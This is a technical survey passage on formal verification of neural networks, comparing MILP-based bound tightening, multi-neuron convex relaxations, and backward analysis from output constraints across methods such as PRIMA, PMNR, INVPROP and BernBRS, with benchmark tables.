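Zhao's team tested the method on digit classifiers from the verification competition, with 256 neurons per layer. The horizon was 2, 3 or 5, depending on the network's depth. They gave each MILP 30 seconds and two CPU threads, and stopped it early if it fixed the phase. A final MILP then had to decide the query, with a limit of 20 minutes in total. These are averages over 85 queries:

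| Source of the bounds | Unfixed ReLUs | Bounds (s) | Final MILP (s) | Queries decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 3.5 | 709 | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 3.5 | 346 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 4.9 | 341 | 61 |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 102 | 121 | 81 | 79 |
| MILP, rolling horizon | 102 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

The MILPs fixed more than half of the ReLUs that α-CROWN had left open, and the final program ran so much faster that the total time fell. However, the team requested 512 CPU threads so that a whole layer could run in parallel, and with fewer threads the 90 seconds would grow accordingly.

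The neurons' ranges were slightly narrower on average with the rolling horizon than with the full network, 12.4 compared with 12.9. This is probably because the time limit stops the larger programs further from their optimum, since a shorter horizon could never give tighter bounds with unlimited time. Measured by the relaxation of the final MILP, however, the full-network bounds were tighter.

The horizon still has to be long enough. On one difficult query, a horizon of 2 fixed no ReLUs in the third and fourth layers, while a horizon of 3 fixed almost as many as the full network did. Removing the 30-second limit on that query increased the tightening time for these layers to more than four hours and fixed few additional ReLUs.

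Whether exact bounds are worth computing also depends on how often the verifier can reuse them. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay study small networks that control a physical system. They link copies of the network through the system's equations to find which states the system can reach after four time steps, so even a small controller becomes a deep network. They then compute how far the state can move in one direction at a time, and reuse the same neuron bounds for every direction.

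They trained 100 controllers with six layers of 10 neurons. LP tightening took 9 seconds per controller, and the final MILP then took 423 seconds and finished within an hour for 86 of them. Full MILP tightening took 1,126 seconds, but the final MILP took only 6 seconds and finished for all 100. The solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved. At these averages, LP tightening is faster overall for a single direction, but MILP tightening is faster for three or more.

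For controllers with one layer of 60 neurons, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 12 directions. A rolling version with one layer per program took under 2 seconds on the six-layer controllers, but it solved only 76 of the 100 problems, no more than plain intervals did. Sosnin and Tsay also found that only the exact bounds narrowed from one time step to the next, as they should for a controller that steers the system back to its target. All the looser methods gave ranges that grew exponentially with depth.

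### Fewer binary variables per program

Liao's team keeps the earlier layers in the program but gives binary variables to only a few ReLUs, leaving the others with their triangle relaxation. Solving a program with K binary variables takes at most 2^K linear programs, and usually far fewer. The method bounds every neuron, layer by layer, so that the programs for later layers start from tight constants.

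How much the bound improves depends on which ReLUs are made exact. To choose them, the method first solves the LP that maximizes the neuron z. If a ReLU feeds directly into z with weight w, its score is w·(v⁺ − ReLU(v)), where v and v⁺ are its input and output in the LP solution. This is how much relaxing that ReLU inflates z at that point. For ReLUs one layer further back, the method estimates how the error passes through the layer in between. Liao and colleagues prove that the score never underestimates how much the bound would improve if that ReLU alone became exact.

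In the running example, one solution of the LP for c is the corner (1, 1), where a⁺ = 2 is correct but b⁺ = 1 should be 0, so a scores 0 and b scores 1. But making b alone exact leaves the bound at 1, just as branching on a did. The bound drops to 0 only when both are exact. In practice the method would encode both, because it gives binary variables to a minimum number of ReLUs regardless of their scores. For the fully connected networks in the experiments, this minimum was 48 for a neuron in the second hidden layer, falling to 6 in the fifth.

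On an image classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, four binary variables chosen by this score gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by an older rule based on weights and ranges. The team also compared partial and full MILPs on one output neuron of this network, using the same hidden-neuron bounds for both. For every time limit between 100 and 2,000 seconds, the full MILP's bound was looser than the one the partial MILP reached in less than a tenth of the time. The full MILP is exact if solved to completion, but if it is stopped early, its bound can be looser than that of a partial MILP that finishes.

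The complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and uses partial MILPs only for the images that remain undecided. The hardest comparison with other tools used a digit classifier with just 500 ReLUs and 100 test images, of which at most 90 could be robust:

| Verifier | Time limit (s) | Images proved robust | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou 2.0 | 10,000 | 28 | 6,200 |
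| Full MILP | 10,000 | 40 | 6,100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,000 | 40 | 1,026 |
| nnenum | 10,000 | 49 | 4,995 |
| Refined β-CROWN | – | 77 | 92 |
| Hybrid MILP | – | 77 | 46 |

Refined β-CROWN computes exact or nearly exact bounds for hidden neurons with full MILPs, then runs ordinary branch and bound. It proved as many images as Hybrid MILP on this network, so most of the improvement over α,β-CROWN seems to come from tightening hidden neurons with MILPs rather than from the choice of binary variables. That choice matters more as networks grow. With eight layers of 200 neurons, Refined β-CROWN left 16% of images undecided and Hybrid MILP left 8%, in similar time. Refined β-CROWN also did not scale to the two largest hard networks.

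The full MILP in the table is a single program for the query, without this preparation, so its poor result is not evidence against MILP tightening. The team also deliberately chose networks that are hard for branch and bound, which favours the method. On a network with over 100,000 ReLUs that was trained for easy verification, α,β-CROWN decided every image in about two seconds, leaving none for the partial MILPs to decide.

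### DeepMIP

A MILP can also tighten a bound computed by back-substitution. For example, the sum of the upper lines for a and b exceeds a⁺ + b⁺ by at least 1 at every input. Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound detached. Their method, DeepMIP, uses a MILP to find the smallest gap and subtracts it from the bound.

For an upper bound on z, let the error be the linear expression after a relaxation step minus the true expression before it. Then z equals the linear expression minus the error, and so

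z ≤ max(linear expression) − min(error).

Ordinary back-substitution uses only the fact that the error is never negative. DeepMIP computes the error's minimum with a MILP at each layer it passes through. Each MILP contains a single layer of ReLUs, with the previous layer's values restricted to a box, so it is usually much easier to solve than the exact program for z. But each bound on a neuron in layer k takes k MILPs.

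Zelazny's team illustrates the idea with two neurons identical to a and b. Their upper lines add up to x1 + 2, and subtracting the error of 1 gives a⁺ + b⁺ ≤ x1 + 1. Subtracting p⁺ = x1 + 1 then gives c ≤ 0, which answers the running query. DeepMIP saves no computation over the per-neuron MILP here, because the linear bound on c is the constant 1, and minimizing 1 − c is the same problem as maximizing c.

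The paper's larger example has three inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden layers of three ReLUs. Plain back-substitution gives an upper bound of 6.6 on the output, and the smallest error in the second hidden layer is 0.4. At the first hidden layer, DeepMIP stops relaxing and maximizes the remaining expression, 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.2·ReLU(x3) + 2.4, directly over the inputs. The paper reports a maximum of 6.4 and subtracts the 0.4 error to get a final bound of 6. But the input (1, −1, 1) gives 4 + 0.2 + 2.4 = 6.6, so the final bound should be 6.2. The true maximum of the output is 6.

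The experiments used a faster version, MiniMIP, which skips the error programs and solves only the final program over the inputs, so each bound takes one MILP regardless of the neuron's depth. MiniMIP finds the exact maximum of c, but would leave the bound in the larger example at 6.6.

On four networks that classify digits, each with five or eight hidden layers, MiniMIP proved 2,378 of 3,829 robustness queries. The same code without the MILPs, which amounts to α-CROWN, proved 1,087. PRIMA, a verifier that uses constraints relating several neurons, proved 2,183. MiniMIP took 5.6 times as long as α-CROWN and 2.5 times as long as PRIMA. The team ran all of its own code on CPUs.

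## Bounds that relate several neurons

The per-neuron MILP proves c ≤ 0 in the running example, but only by branching on both a and b. One extra linear inequality lets an ordinary LP prove the same bound without branching:

a⁺ + b⁺ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1

The separate triangles give only the bound (a + b)/2 + 2. Since (a + b)/2 = x1, the joint inequality is the same bound that DeepMIP computed with a MILP. Subtracting p⁺ again gives c ≤ 0, which answers the query.

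### Why separate triangles miss it

For the true ReLU outputs, the joint inequality is equivalent to |a| + |b| ≤ 2, the diamond from the section on linear programs. This holds in the example because a + b = 2·x1 and a − b = 2·x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. The separate intervals for a and b do not imply it, because they allow a = b = 2, where a⁺ + b⁺ is 4 and the right side of the inequality is 3. A solver therefore needs the joint range of a and b before it can safely add the inequality.

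The LP already excludes a = b = 2, since its constraints include the input box and the equations for a and b. The solver loses precision earlier, when it builds each triangle from a single neuron's interval. Salman and colleagues list this first among the possible causes of the convex relaxation barrier.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, cite a proof that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, however the network is built.

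One way past the barrier still relaxes each ReLU separately, but over all the inputs to its weighted sum instead of over the sum alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) derives the tightest such relaxation when those inputs lie in a box. For the running example, it gives a⁺ ≤ min(x1, x2) + 1 and b⁺ ≤ min(x1, −x2) + 1. At the input (1, 0), this lowers the limit on a⁺ from 1.5 to 1, its exact value. But at (0, 0) it still allows a⁺ = b⁺ = 1, so the LP's upper bound on c stays at 1. Lowering that bound requires a constraint that contains both a⁺ and b⁺.

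### k-ReLU and PRIMA

The first general method for finding such constraints was k-ReLU, from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Their example happens to use the same a and b, and arrives at the same joint inequality. For a group of k unfixed ReLUs in one layer, the method works as follows:

1. Bound every sum of the k pre-activation values with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, leaving out the sum with only zeros. These 3^k − 1 bounds enclose the group's joint range.
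2. Cut this region into 2^k pieces, one for each combination of phases. Every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece.
3. Compute the convex hull of the pieces, which is the smallest convex region containing them all. Each of its flat sides is a linear inequality over the group's inputs and outputs.

For a and b, the first step gives the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, and the second cuts it into four triangles. A linear inequality holds on a whole piece if it holds at the corners. The expression a⁺ + b⁺ − (a + b)/2 equals 1 at all four corners of the diamond and 0 at its centre, so 1 is its smallest upper bound. The hull is defined by this bound and the lower edges of the two neurons' triangle relaxations. The upper edges are redundant because the other constraints imply them.

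On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, treating ReLUs in pairs shrank the volume of the box around the outputs by a factor of about 9 million. If that reduction is spread evenly over the ten outputs, each output's range becomes about five times narrower. Under the same assumption, groups of three make each range about eight times narrower.

The effect on proofs was smaller but still substantial. Of 100 images tested on a small convolutional network, separate triangles proved 20 robust and k-ReLU proved 35. k-ReLU with randomly chosen groups of neurons proved 34, so the choice of groups hardly mattered there. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples or to be easy to verify benefited less. On the largest of these, with over 100,000 neurons, k-ReLU proved 245 images robust and DeepPoly alone proved 243.

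Computing exact convex hulls takes time exponential in k, which limited k-ReLU to a few mostly separate groups. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PRIMA*, replaced them with slightly larger hulls that take polynomial time to compute. PRIMA can therefore use many overlapping groups of three or four neurons, and on ReLU networks it proved robustness for up to 20% more images than earlier verifiers. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, used PRIMA's constraints inside a complete verifier. For functions such as the sigmoid, the method in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (2025) computes joint constraints 400 times faster on average than PRIMA's procedure and produces about half as many.

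### Why case splits remain necessary

In the running example, the joint relaxation gives the exact range of c because c is a weighted sum of values from one layer. A linear expression reaches its minimum and maximum over a convex hull at points that the actual network can produce. With another layer of ReLUs, the range may no longer be exact.

Mao and colleagues give an example in which even the best joint relaxation of each layer produces a loose lower bound. The network's first layer has two ReLU outputs, u1 and u2, and its later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. One input gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0) and another gives (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the final output is 0. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0, but no input produces (1, 1), and the true minimum is 1.

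They prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, even when any fixed number of consecutive layers are relaxed together. Splitting the input region into convex pieces removes this problem, and joint relaxations need fewer pieces than separate triangle relaxations. Joint constraints can therefore reduce the number of splits a complete verifier needs, but they cannot replace splitting.

### Partial multi-neuron relaxation

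Computing joint constraints for a whole network can take longer than the search they are meant to shorten. Shmuel and Katz therefore compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. Their method, partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR), runs inside Marabou before the first case split. Some other methods learn joint inequalities from closed branches of the search, so they have none at this stage.

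PMNR starts with DeepPoly's bounds and then scores every unfixed neuron. It derives linear bounds on the network's output that hold in each phase of the neuron, combines them over the phases, and uses the average width of the resulting output range as the score. It then selects the d highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score, where d is 2 or 3. Shmuel and Katz adapted the score from a rule for choosing case splits, reasoning that both tasks involve finding neurons whose separate relaxations are too loose.

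For the chosen neurons v₁ to v_d, PMNR generates inequalities of the form

ε₁(v₁⁺ − s₁v₁) + … + ε_d(v_d⁺ − s_dv_d) ≤ t,

where each ε is −1, 0 or 1 and each s is the slope of one of DeepPoly's two lines for that neuron. At least two of the ε must be non-zero, since otherwise the inequality would not relate different neurons. Of the 3^d combinations, this excludes the one with only zeros and the 2d with a single non-zero entry. The remaining 3^d − 2d − 1 come to 4 for two neurons and 20 for three. The paper calls this the number of hyperplanes, but it uses each combination twice, once with the upper lines' slopes and once with the lower lines'. Its worked example accordingly has eight inequalities for two neurons.

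Everything except t is now fixed, so PMNR needs no convex hull. It finds t by going through the 2^d phase combinations, bounding the left side in each, and keeping the largest result. Suppose it has chosen a and b in the running example. Their upper lines both have slope 1/2, so with ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 the left side is a⁺ + b⁺ − (a + b)/2. The four cases are:

| Phases | Left side | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
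| a and b active | (a + b)/2 = x1 | 1 |
| only a active | (a − b)/2 = x2 | 1 |
| only b active | (b − a)/2 = −x2 | 1 |
| neither active | −(a + b)/2 = −x1 | 1 |

This gives t = 1, which is the joint inequality from the start of this section. The calculation covers the same four cases as a search that splits on both neurons, but it produces one inequality that holds in all four, so the search can use its consequences without splitting.

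In larger networks, each case is an LP over the relaxed network, and PMNR bounds it through the dual. As in β-CROWN, any non-negative multipliers give a sound t, and gradient steps improve the multipliers. PMNR uses the inequalities it has already found as constraints when it optimizes the next one. It bounds each left side once without fixing phases and once for every phase combination. Two neurons have 8 left sides and 4 phase combinations, so they need 8 × 5 = 40 optimizations. Three neurons have 40 left sides and 8 phase combinations, so they need 40 × 9 = 360.

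Finally, PMNR tightens the bounds on individual neurons by solving LPs forwards and backwards through the network, using the joint inequalities and the query's output constraint. It repeats the whole procedure until no bound changes or it has done ten rounds. It passes only the numeric bounds to the search, although Shmuel and Katz suggest using the joint inequalities there in future work.

### Results in Marabou

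Shmuel and Katz tested PMNR on 344 robustness queries about MNIST digit classifiers with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, with a limit of 14,100 seconds (almost four hours) per query. They compared three ways of computing the initial bounds: DeepPoly alone, PMNR, and a version called PMNR-ALL that generates joint inequalities for nearly all unfixed neurons. After each split, all three used DeepPoly. Most of the networks use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Each cell gives the number of queries solved, followed by the mean time in seconds for those queries:

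| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 (129) | 100 (67) | 40 (5,003) |
| LeakyReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 (501) | 98 (294) | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 (16) | 29 (1,321) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign, max | 36 | 18 (6,742) | 18 (6,138) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear, softmax | 36 | 10 (46) | 29 (54) | 36 (6,485) |
| LeakyReLU, sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19) | 27 (22) | 18 (50) |
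| All | 344 | 202 (751) | 301 (619) | 94 (4,622) |

(The paper's text says that DeepPoly solved 156 queries on the first four networks, but the table's rows add up to 174. The 40% improvement that the text reports also fits 174.)

PMNR solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of the 99 extra queries were on one network, the LeakyReLU network with eight layers of 100 neurons. PMNR-ALL usually spent too long on the initial bounds, but on the network with bilinear and softmax layers it solved all 36 queries, while PMNR solved 29. Shmuel and Katz wrote PMNR-ALL as a stand-in for full multi-neuron methods, so its results do not show how PRIMA or k-ReLU would have performed.

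The mean times are hard to compare because each covers only the queries that the method solved. On the 14×28 network, PMNR appears to be about 80 times slower than DeepPoly. But three queries at about 12,600 seconds each would be enough to produce PMNR's mean of 1,321 seconds, even if its other 26 took only 16 seconds each. The overall means leave out the many queries on which DeepPoly failed. Counting every unsolved query as the full 14,100 seconds gives an average of about 6,300 seconds for DeepPoly and 2,300 for PMNR. On most of the networks, DeepPoly was still faster on several dozen easy queries, because they did not need the tighter bounds.

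Further runs changed one part of the method at a time:

- **Random neurons:** Choosing the neurons at random reduced the total from 301 to 273. The whole difference came from the two networks that mix ReLU with sign and max, or with bilinear and softmax layers. On the other four networks together, random choice solved just as many queries as the score.
- **One round:** Stopping after one round instead of ten still solved 298 queries and reduced the mean time from 619 to 451 seconds.
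- **No joint inequalities:** Forward and backward LPs alone solved 194 queries, fewer than DeepPoly. On the 8×100 network they solved 33, the same as DeepPoly.

The last result suggests that most of the gain comes from the joint inequalities rather than the LPs. However, PMNR also tunes the slopes of its single-neuron lines before the final LPs, and none of these runs isolates the effect of that tuning. For four of the six networks, all 36 queries concern the same image, so the queries are also less varied than their number suggests.

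## Backward analysis from the output constraint

Most of the bounds so far hold for every input in the input region, but the query concerns only the inputs that lead to the bad output. There may be few or no such inputs, yet a forward bound must still hold for all the others.

Backward analysis starts from the output constraint and derives bounds on earlier neurons. The running example used a simple form of this analysis, applying the row and ReLU rules to refute y ≥ 3. Linear programs and their duals can give tighter bounds.

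### Bounds that hold only for the query

Suppose the query in the running example is instead whether c ≤ −0.75 is possible. Solving c's row for p⁺ gives p⁺ = a⁺ + b⁺ − c ≥ 0.75. Since p⁺ = x1 + 1, this means x1 ≥ −0.25. Solving for a⁺ gives a⁺ = c + p⁺ − b⁺ ≤ −0.75 + 2 − 0 = 1.25, and b⁺ has the same upper bound. The new bound on x1 raises the lower bounds on a and b to −1.25, after which the original rows tighten no further bounds.

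An LP that contains the whole network and the constraint c ≤ −0.75 does better, because it can combine the lower edges of the two triangles:

- a⁺ ≥ a and b⁺ ≥ b give c ≥ 2·x1 − (x1 + 1) = x1 − 1, so x1 ≤ 0.25.
- a⁺ ≥ 0 and b⁺ ≥ 0 give c ≥ −x1 − 1, so x1 ≥ −0.25.
- The two mixed choices give c ≥ x2 − 1 and c ≥ −x2 − 1, so x2 also lies in [−0.25, 0.25].

The remaining inputs form a square with one sixteenth of the original area. This square is the exact set of solutions, since c = max(|x1|, |x2|) − 1. The ranges of a and b shrink from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 0.5], so the triangle's upper bound on a⁺ at a = 0 falls from 1 to 0.25.

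These bounds are sound for this query because every solution satisfies them, but they don't hold over the whole input region, which includes points that violate them, such as (1, 0). If the solver kept them for a later query about c ≥ −0.5, it would exclude every solution and wrongly answer UNSAT, so it has to discard them whenever the output constraint changes. Sosnin and Tsay could reuse one set of neuron bounds for every direction only because those bounds came from the input region alone.

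An empty interval at any neuron proves that the query is UNSAT. For an UNSAT query, perfect backward bounds would be empty at every neuron.

For the original query, y ≥ 0.5, a backward pass achieves little at first. The constraint requires c to be active and at least 0.5, but the relaxation allows c = 1 at every input in the square, so this excludes no inputs. The LPs leave the bounds on a and b at [−2, 2] and fix neither ReLU.

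The constraint becomes useful after a split on a. In the active branch, c = x2 − 1 + b⁺, and the triangle for b gives c ≤ a/2. The requirement c ≥ 0.5 then implies a ≥ 1, which restricts both inputs to [0, 1] and b to [−1, 1]. The tighter bounds on b give a smaller triangle, and the LP now gives c ≤ (a − 1)/2, which reaches 0.5 only at the input (1, 1). At that input b = 0, so b⁺ = 0 and c = 0, which contradicts c ≥ 0.5. The same method rules out the inactive branch. Repeated LPs with the output constraint therefore need one case split, whereas the row and ReLU rules needed two.

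### The forward-backward algorithm

These LPs contain the whole network, which is expensive when the network is deep. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, use smaller ones and alternate them with forward propagation. Their algorithm stores two abstract elements for each layer, one from the forward passes and one from the backward passes. An abstract element is a compact description of a region that contains all the values the layer can take, such as DeepPoly's lines and numeric bounds. At the start, the backward elements allow everything. Each round then runs as follows:

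1. **Forward pass.** For each layer, push both elements of the previous layer through the layer's operation and intersect the results. This intersection, called the meet, becomes the new forward element.
2. **Output check.** Intersect the output layer's element with the output constraint. If nothing remains, return UNSAT.
3. **Backward pass.** Working back from the output to the first hidden layer, minimize and maximize each neuron with an LP. Its constraints are the output constraint, the relaxed network from the current layer onwards, and the known bounds on the neurons in that part.
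4. **Update.** Restrict the layer's forward element to the new bounds and intersect it with the old backward element. If the result is empty, return UNSAT.

The rounds continue until a round fixes no more phases, usually within six rounds. If the query is still open, a MILP solver then tries to solve it using the tightened bounds.

The algorithm is sound because it maintains the invariant that both elements of a layer contain every value the layer takes on an input that solves the query. If this holds for one layer, pushing either element forward gives a region that contains all such values in the next layer, and the intersection of the two regions contains them too. In the backward pass, every solution satisfies all the LP's constraints. Leaving out the earlier layers can only enlarge the LP's feasible region, so its minimum and maximum remain valid bounds. The algorithm intersects each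 new backward element with the old one, so the backward element never gets looser.

Leaving out the earlier layers loses information. For the query c ≤ −0.75, the LP for a⁺ contains only a⁺, b⁺, p⁺ and c, so it does not encode that a, b and p share their inputs. It gives a⁺ ≤ 1.25, the same bound as the row rule. The algorithm also never refines the input layer, so it would not find that x1 ≤ 0.25. In a deeper network, the LPs can be stronger than row rules because several later neurons constrain the same layer at once.

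The backward pass requires two LPs per neuron in each round. The LPs for the first hidden layer are the largest, whereas in forward LP tightening they are the smallest. The solver can refine only some of the neurons, though Wu and colleagues refine all of them. If the network has skip connections, the solver can refine a layer only after refining every layer that uses its output.

### A contradiction inside the network

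Wu and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs in [0, 1], two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs, x10 and x11. The activation is Leaky ReLU, which here multiplies negative inputs by 0.1. The property is that x11 always exceeds x10, so the bad output is x10 ≥ x11. DeepPoly's output bounds are too loose to rule out that case.

The backward pass first uses x10 ≥ x11 to raise the lower bound on x10 and reduce the upper bound on x11. In the last hidden layer, an LP then lowers the upper bound on neuron x9 to −0.275. The neuron's interval is now [−0.3, −0.275], which is entirely negative, so its activation is fixed to the piece with slope 0.1 and needs no relaxation.

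One layer earlier, the LPs put the neuron x4 in [−7.5, −1.5]. A bad output would therefore require x4 to be at most −1.5. But the forward pass has already shown that x4 lies in [−0.1, 1] for every input in the region. The intervals do not overlap, so the query is UNSAT, without any case split. (The paper defines x4 as the Leaky ReLU of the two inputs' sum, which would give it the range [0, 2] instead. That range misses the backward interval too.)

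The contradiction appears in the middle of the network, where the forward and backward descriptions meet. Each relaxed layer makes a description looser, so each of these loses less precision than one carried through the whole network.

### Results on Decima and MNIST

Wu's team developed the method for the neural job scheduler Decima. Each job is a graph of stages, and Decima scores every stage that is ready to run and picks the one with the highest score. Its network passes messages along these graphs and is equivalent to a feed-forward network of 140 layers. With ten jobs, the network has a median of 10,997 Leaky ReLUs, so solving even two LPs for each would require about 22,000 LPs per round.

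The property is strategy-proofness: a user cannot get a job scheduled earlier by overstating its size. In the main experiment, the user could exaggerate a stage's total duration and number of tasks by up to 20 times. The team chose scheduling states in which the top two jobs had close scores, which makes the queries harder. Each query had a one-hour limit and 32 threads. In all three versions below, a MILP solver handled whatever the bounds left open. The times are averages over solved queries:

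| Bounds before the MILP | 5 jobs: solved of 66 | Time (s) | 10 jobs: solved of 232 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 26 | 1,259 | 207 | 221 |
| One backward pass | 46 | 677 | 224 | 206 |
| Repeated passes | 49 | 777 | 226 | 324 |

A single backward pass produced most of the gain. The forward-only version was faster on some easy queries. Backward passes helped once the time limit exceeded about 100 seconds, and repeating them helped only beyond about 1,000 seconds. With a two-hour limit for each of the 23 remaining queries, a single backward pass solved one and repeated passes solved four.

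Overall, the team proved the property for 257 queries and found counterexamples for 20, so Decima is not always strategy-proof. (The paper also counts 28 queries as unknown, which brings the total to 305 instead of 298.)

A second experiment removed the MILP solver, so that only the bounds could prove a property. The user could now exaggerate by at most 8 times. The team also tested robustness on two MNIST digit classifiers with Leaky ReLUs, with a maximum change of 0.02 per pixel. These are the numbers of queries proved:

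| Queries | Forward only | One backward pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decima, 5 jobs (66) | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| Decima, 10 jobs (232) | 0 | 83 | 94 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 neurons (100) | 31 | 52 | 56 |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 neurons (100) | 24 | 43 | 46 |

On the MNIST networks, repeated passes proved 85% more queries than forward analysis, but took two to four seconds per proof, compared with one to two seconds for forward analysis.

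These results are hard to reconcile with those of Shmuel and Katz, who used the same two MNIST benchmarks. Their forward and backward LPs alone solved only 33 queries on the larger network, even with a full search, while Wu's team proved 46 without any search. The output constraint may explain part of the difference, because Shmuel and Katz define robustness as a limit on how far any output may move, while the usual definition only requires the predicted class to stay the same.

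Backward analysis depends on the form of the output constraint, because an LP can include several linear conditions that must all hold, but not a choice between them. "Some stage of this job gets the highest score" is such a choice, and the direct approach is to analyse each stage separately. Decima scores every stage with the same small network, which lets Wu's team replace all the stages in question with a single stand-in, whose inputs can take any value in the smallest box that contains the real stages' inputs. If the stand-in cannot get the highest score, neither can any of the real stages. If the proof fails, the method removes one stage from the group, analyses it separately, and tries again. On 66 ten-job queries with at least four such stages, this roughly halved the total time, from 33,061 to 16,028 seconds.

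This method is the forward-backward analysis that Wu and colleagues list for Marabou 2.0.

### INVPROP

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) uses the output constraint without an LP solver. Its algorithm, INVPROP, runs on GPUs and computes bounds from the dual of the LP, as α-CROWN and β-CROWN do. INVPROP adds a multiplier γ ≥ 0 for the output constraint.

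The query c ≤ −0.75 shows how this works. For every solution, c + 0.75 is at most 0, so subtracting γ(c + 0.75) from x1 can only increase it. Therefore

x1 ≤ max [x1 − γ(c + 0.75)],

where the maximum is over the whole input region. The output constraint is now part of the expression to maximize, so back-substitution can handle it. With slope 1 for the lower lines of a and b, c ≥ x1 − 1, and the expression in brackets is at most (1 − γ)x1 + 0.25γ. Setting γ = 0 gives x1 ≤ 1, the bound from the input region. Setting γ = 1 gives x1 ≤ 0.25, the same as the LP. For the lower bound, slope 0 and γ = 1 give x1 ≥ −0.25.

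Every γ ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so INVPROP tunes the multipliers and slopes by gradient steps. Kotha and colleagues point out that the expression to optimize is the output of an ordinary network with an extra connection from the chosen neuron to the output. Existing tools can therefore compute the bound, and INVPROP is now part of α,β-CROWN.

With an output constraint, a neuron's bound depends on the bounds in later layers as well as earlier ones, so a single sweep from input to output is not enough. INVPROP starts with forward bounds, then works back from the last hidden layer to the input, and repeats this while the result improves. Refining every layer this way takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth, so the experiments on large networks used the output constraint only for layers near the output.

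For robustness queries, the gains were modest. The team tested 50 images on each of four MNIST networks. DeepSRGR, an earlier verifier, uses the output constraint through an LP solver:

| Hidden layers | DeepSRGR: proved | Time (s) | α,β-CROWN: proved | Time (s) | With INVPROP: proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 35 | 781 | 45 | 7.4 | 45 | 6.4 |
| 6 × 100 | 31 | 1,689 | 38 | 6.7 | 39 | 8.7 |
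| 6 × 200 | 31 | 6,178 | 29 | 5.4 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 9 × 200 | 36 | 8,960 | 37 | 3.2 | 40 | 1.9 |

INVPROP added five proofs to the 149 that α,β-CROWN found without it. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 348 of 464 queries without tightening any hidden layer. It proved 48 of the other 116 within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP raised this to 54.

The improvement was much larger when the input region was wide. One task was to find all the states from which a controlled system would hit an obstacle up to ten steps later. The input region is the whole state space, so forward bounds contain almost no information, and it has to come from the output constraint instead. For a simple system with two state variables, an earlier LP-based method took 43 seconds to find a region about 4,000 times larger than the true one. INVPROP took 18 seconds, and its region was 1.46 times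 the true size. On a model of a quadrotor drone, the paper reports a region 257 times smaller than the earlier method's, but the volumes in its table differ by a factor of about 2,570.

The shape of the true region also limits how tightly any single set of bounds can enclose it. In another test, Kotha's team enclosed all inputs that a classifier treats as familiar, a region that is not convex. With exact MILP bounds, the enclosing region was 1.47 times the size of the true one and took 1,562 seconds to compute. With INVPROP, it was 4.39 times the size but took under four seconds. When the team split the input space into four parts and ran INVPROP on each, the combined region was 1.14 times the size and took 12 seconds in total.

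INVPROP also has a use in Marabou. Shmuel and Katz use a generalized version of it to compute the limits of their joint inequalities.

### Backward intervals

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, propagate the output constraint backwards with intervals alone. Their networks use Bernstein polynomials as activation functions instead of ReLUs. Each backward pass works as follows:

1. Apply the row rules to each equation of a layer, solved for one incoming value at a time.
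2. Intersect the intervals that different equations give for the same value with its forward interval. If the result is empty, discard this part of the input region.
3. Convert the interval on each neuron's output into one on its input by inverting the activation function.
4. Continue with the layer before, until the inputs are reached.

Step 3 generalizes the ReLU rules that derive input bounds from output bounds. A polynomial has no such simple rule, so BernBRS finds the new input bounds by bisection, using 60 halvings in the experiments. For each bound, it keeps the outer end of the final bisection interval, so the bound may be slightly too loose but never too tight. This method requires the activation to be monotonic over the neuron's current input interval. If BernBRS cannot certify this, it leaves the interval unchanged.

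After the last layer, BernBRS also computes a linear lower bound on the output in terms of the inputs, using back-substitution. An input can reach the target only if this lower bound satisfies the output constraint. In the running example, c ≥ x1 − 1 and c ≤ −0.75 give x1 ≤ 0.25 without an LP. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also uses linear constraints to shrink the domain, which quickly tightens hidden-layer bounds during branch and bound.

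BernBRS alternates these backward passes with forward bounding and splits the parts of the input region that remain undecided. It produces an outer region that contains every input that reaches the target, and an inner region that contains only such inputs. Albool and Shoukry tested it on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, choosing targets that about half of the inputs reached. They compared it with a CROWN-based method that splits the input region and ran for about the same time.

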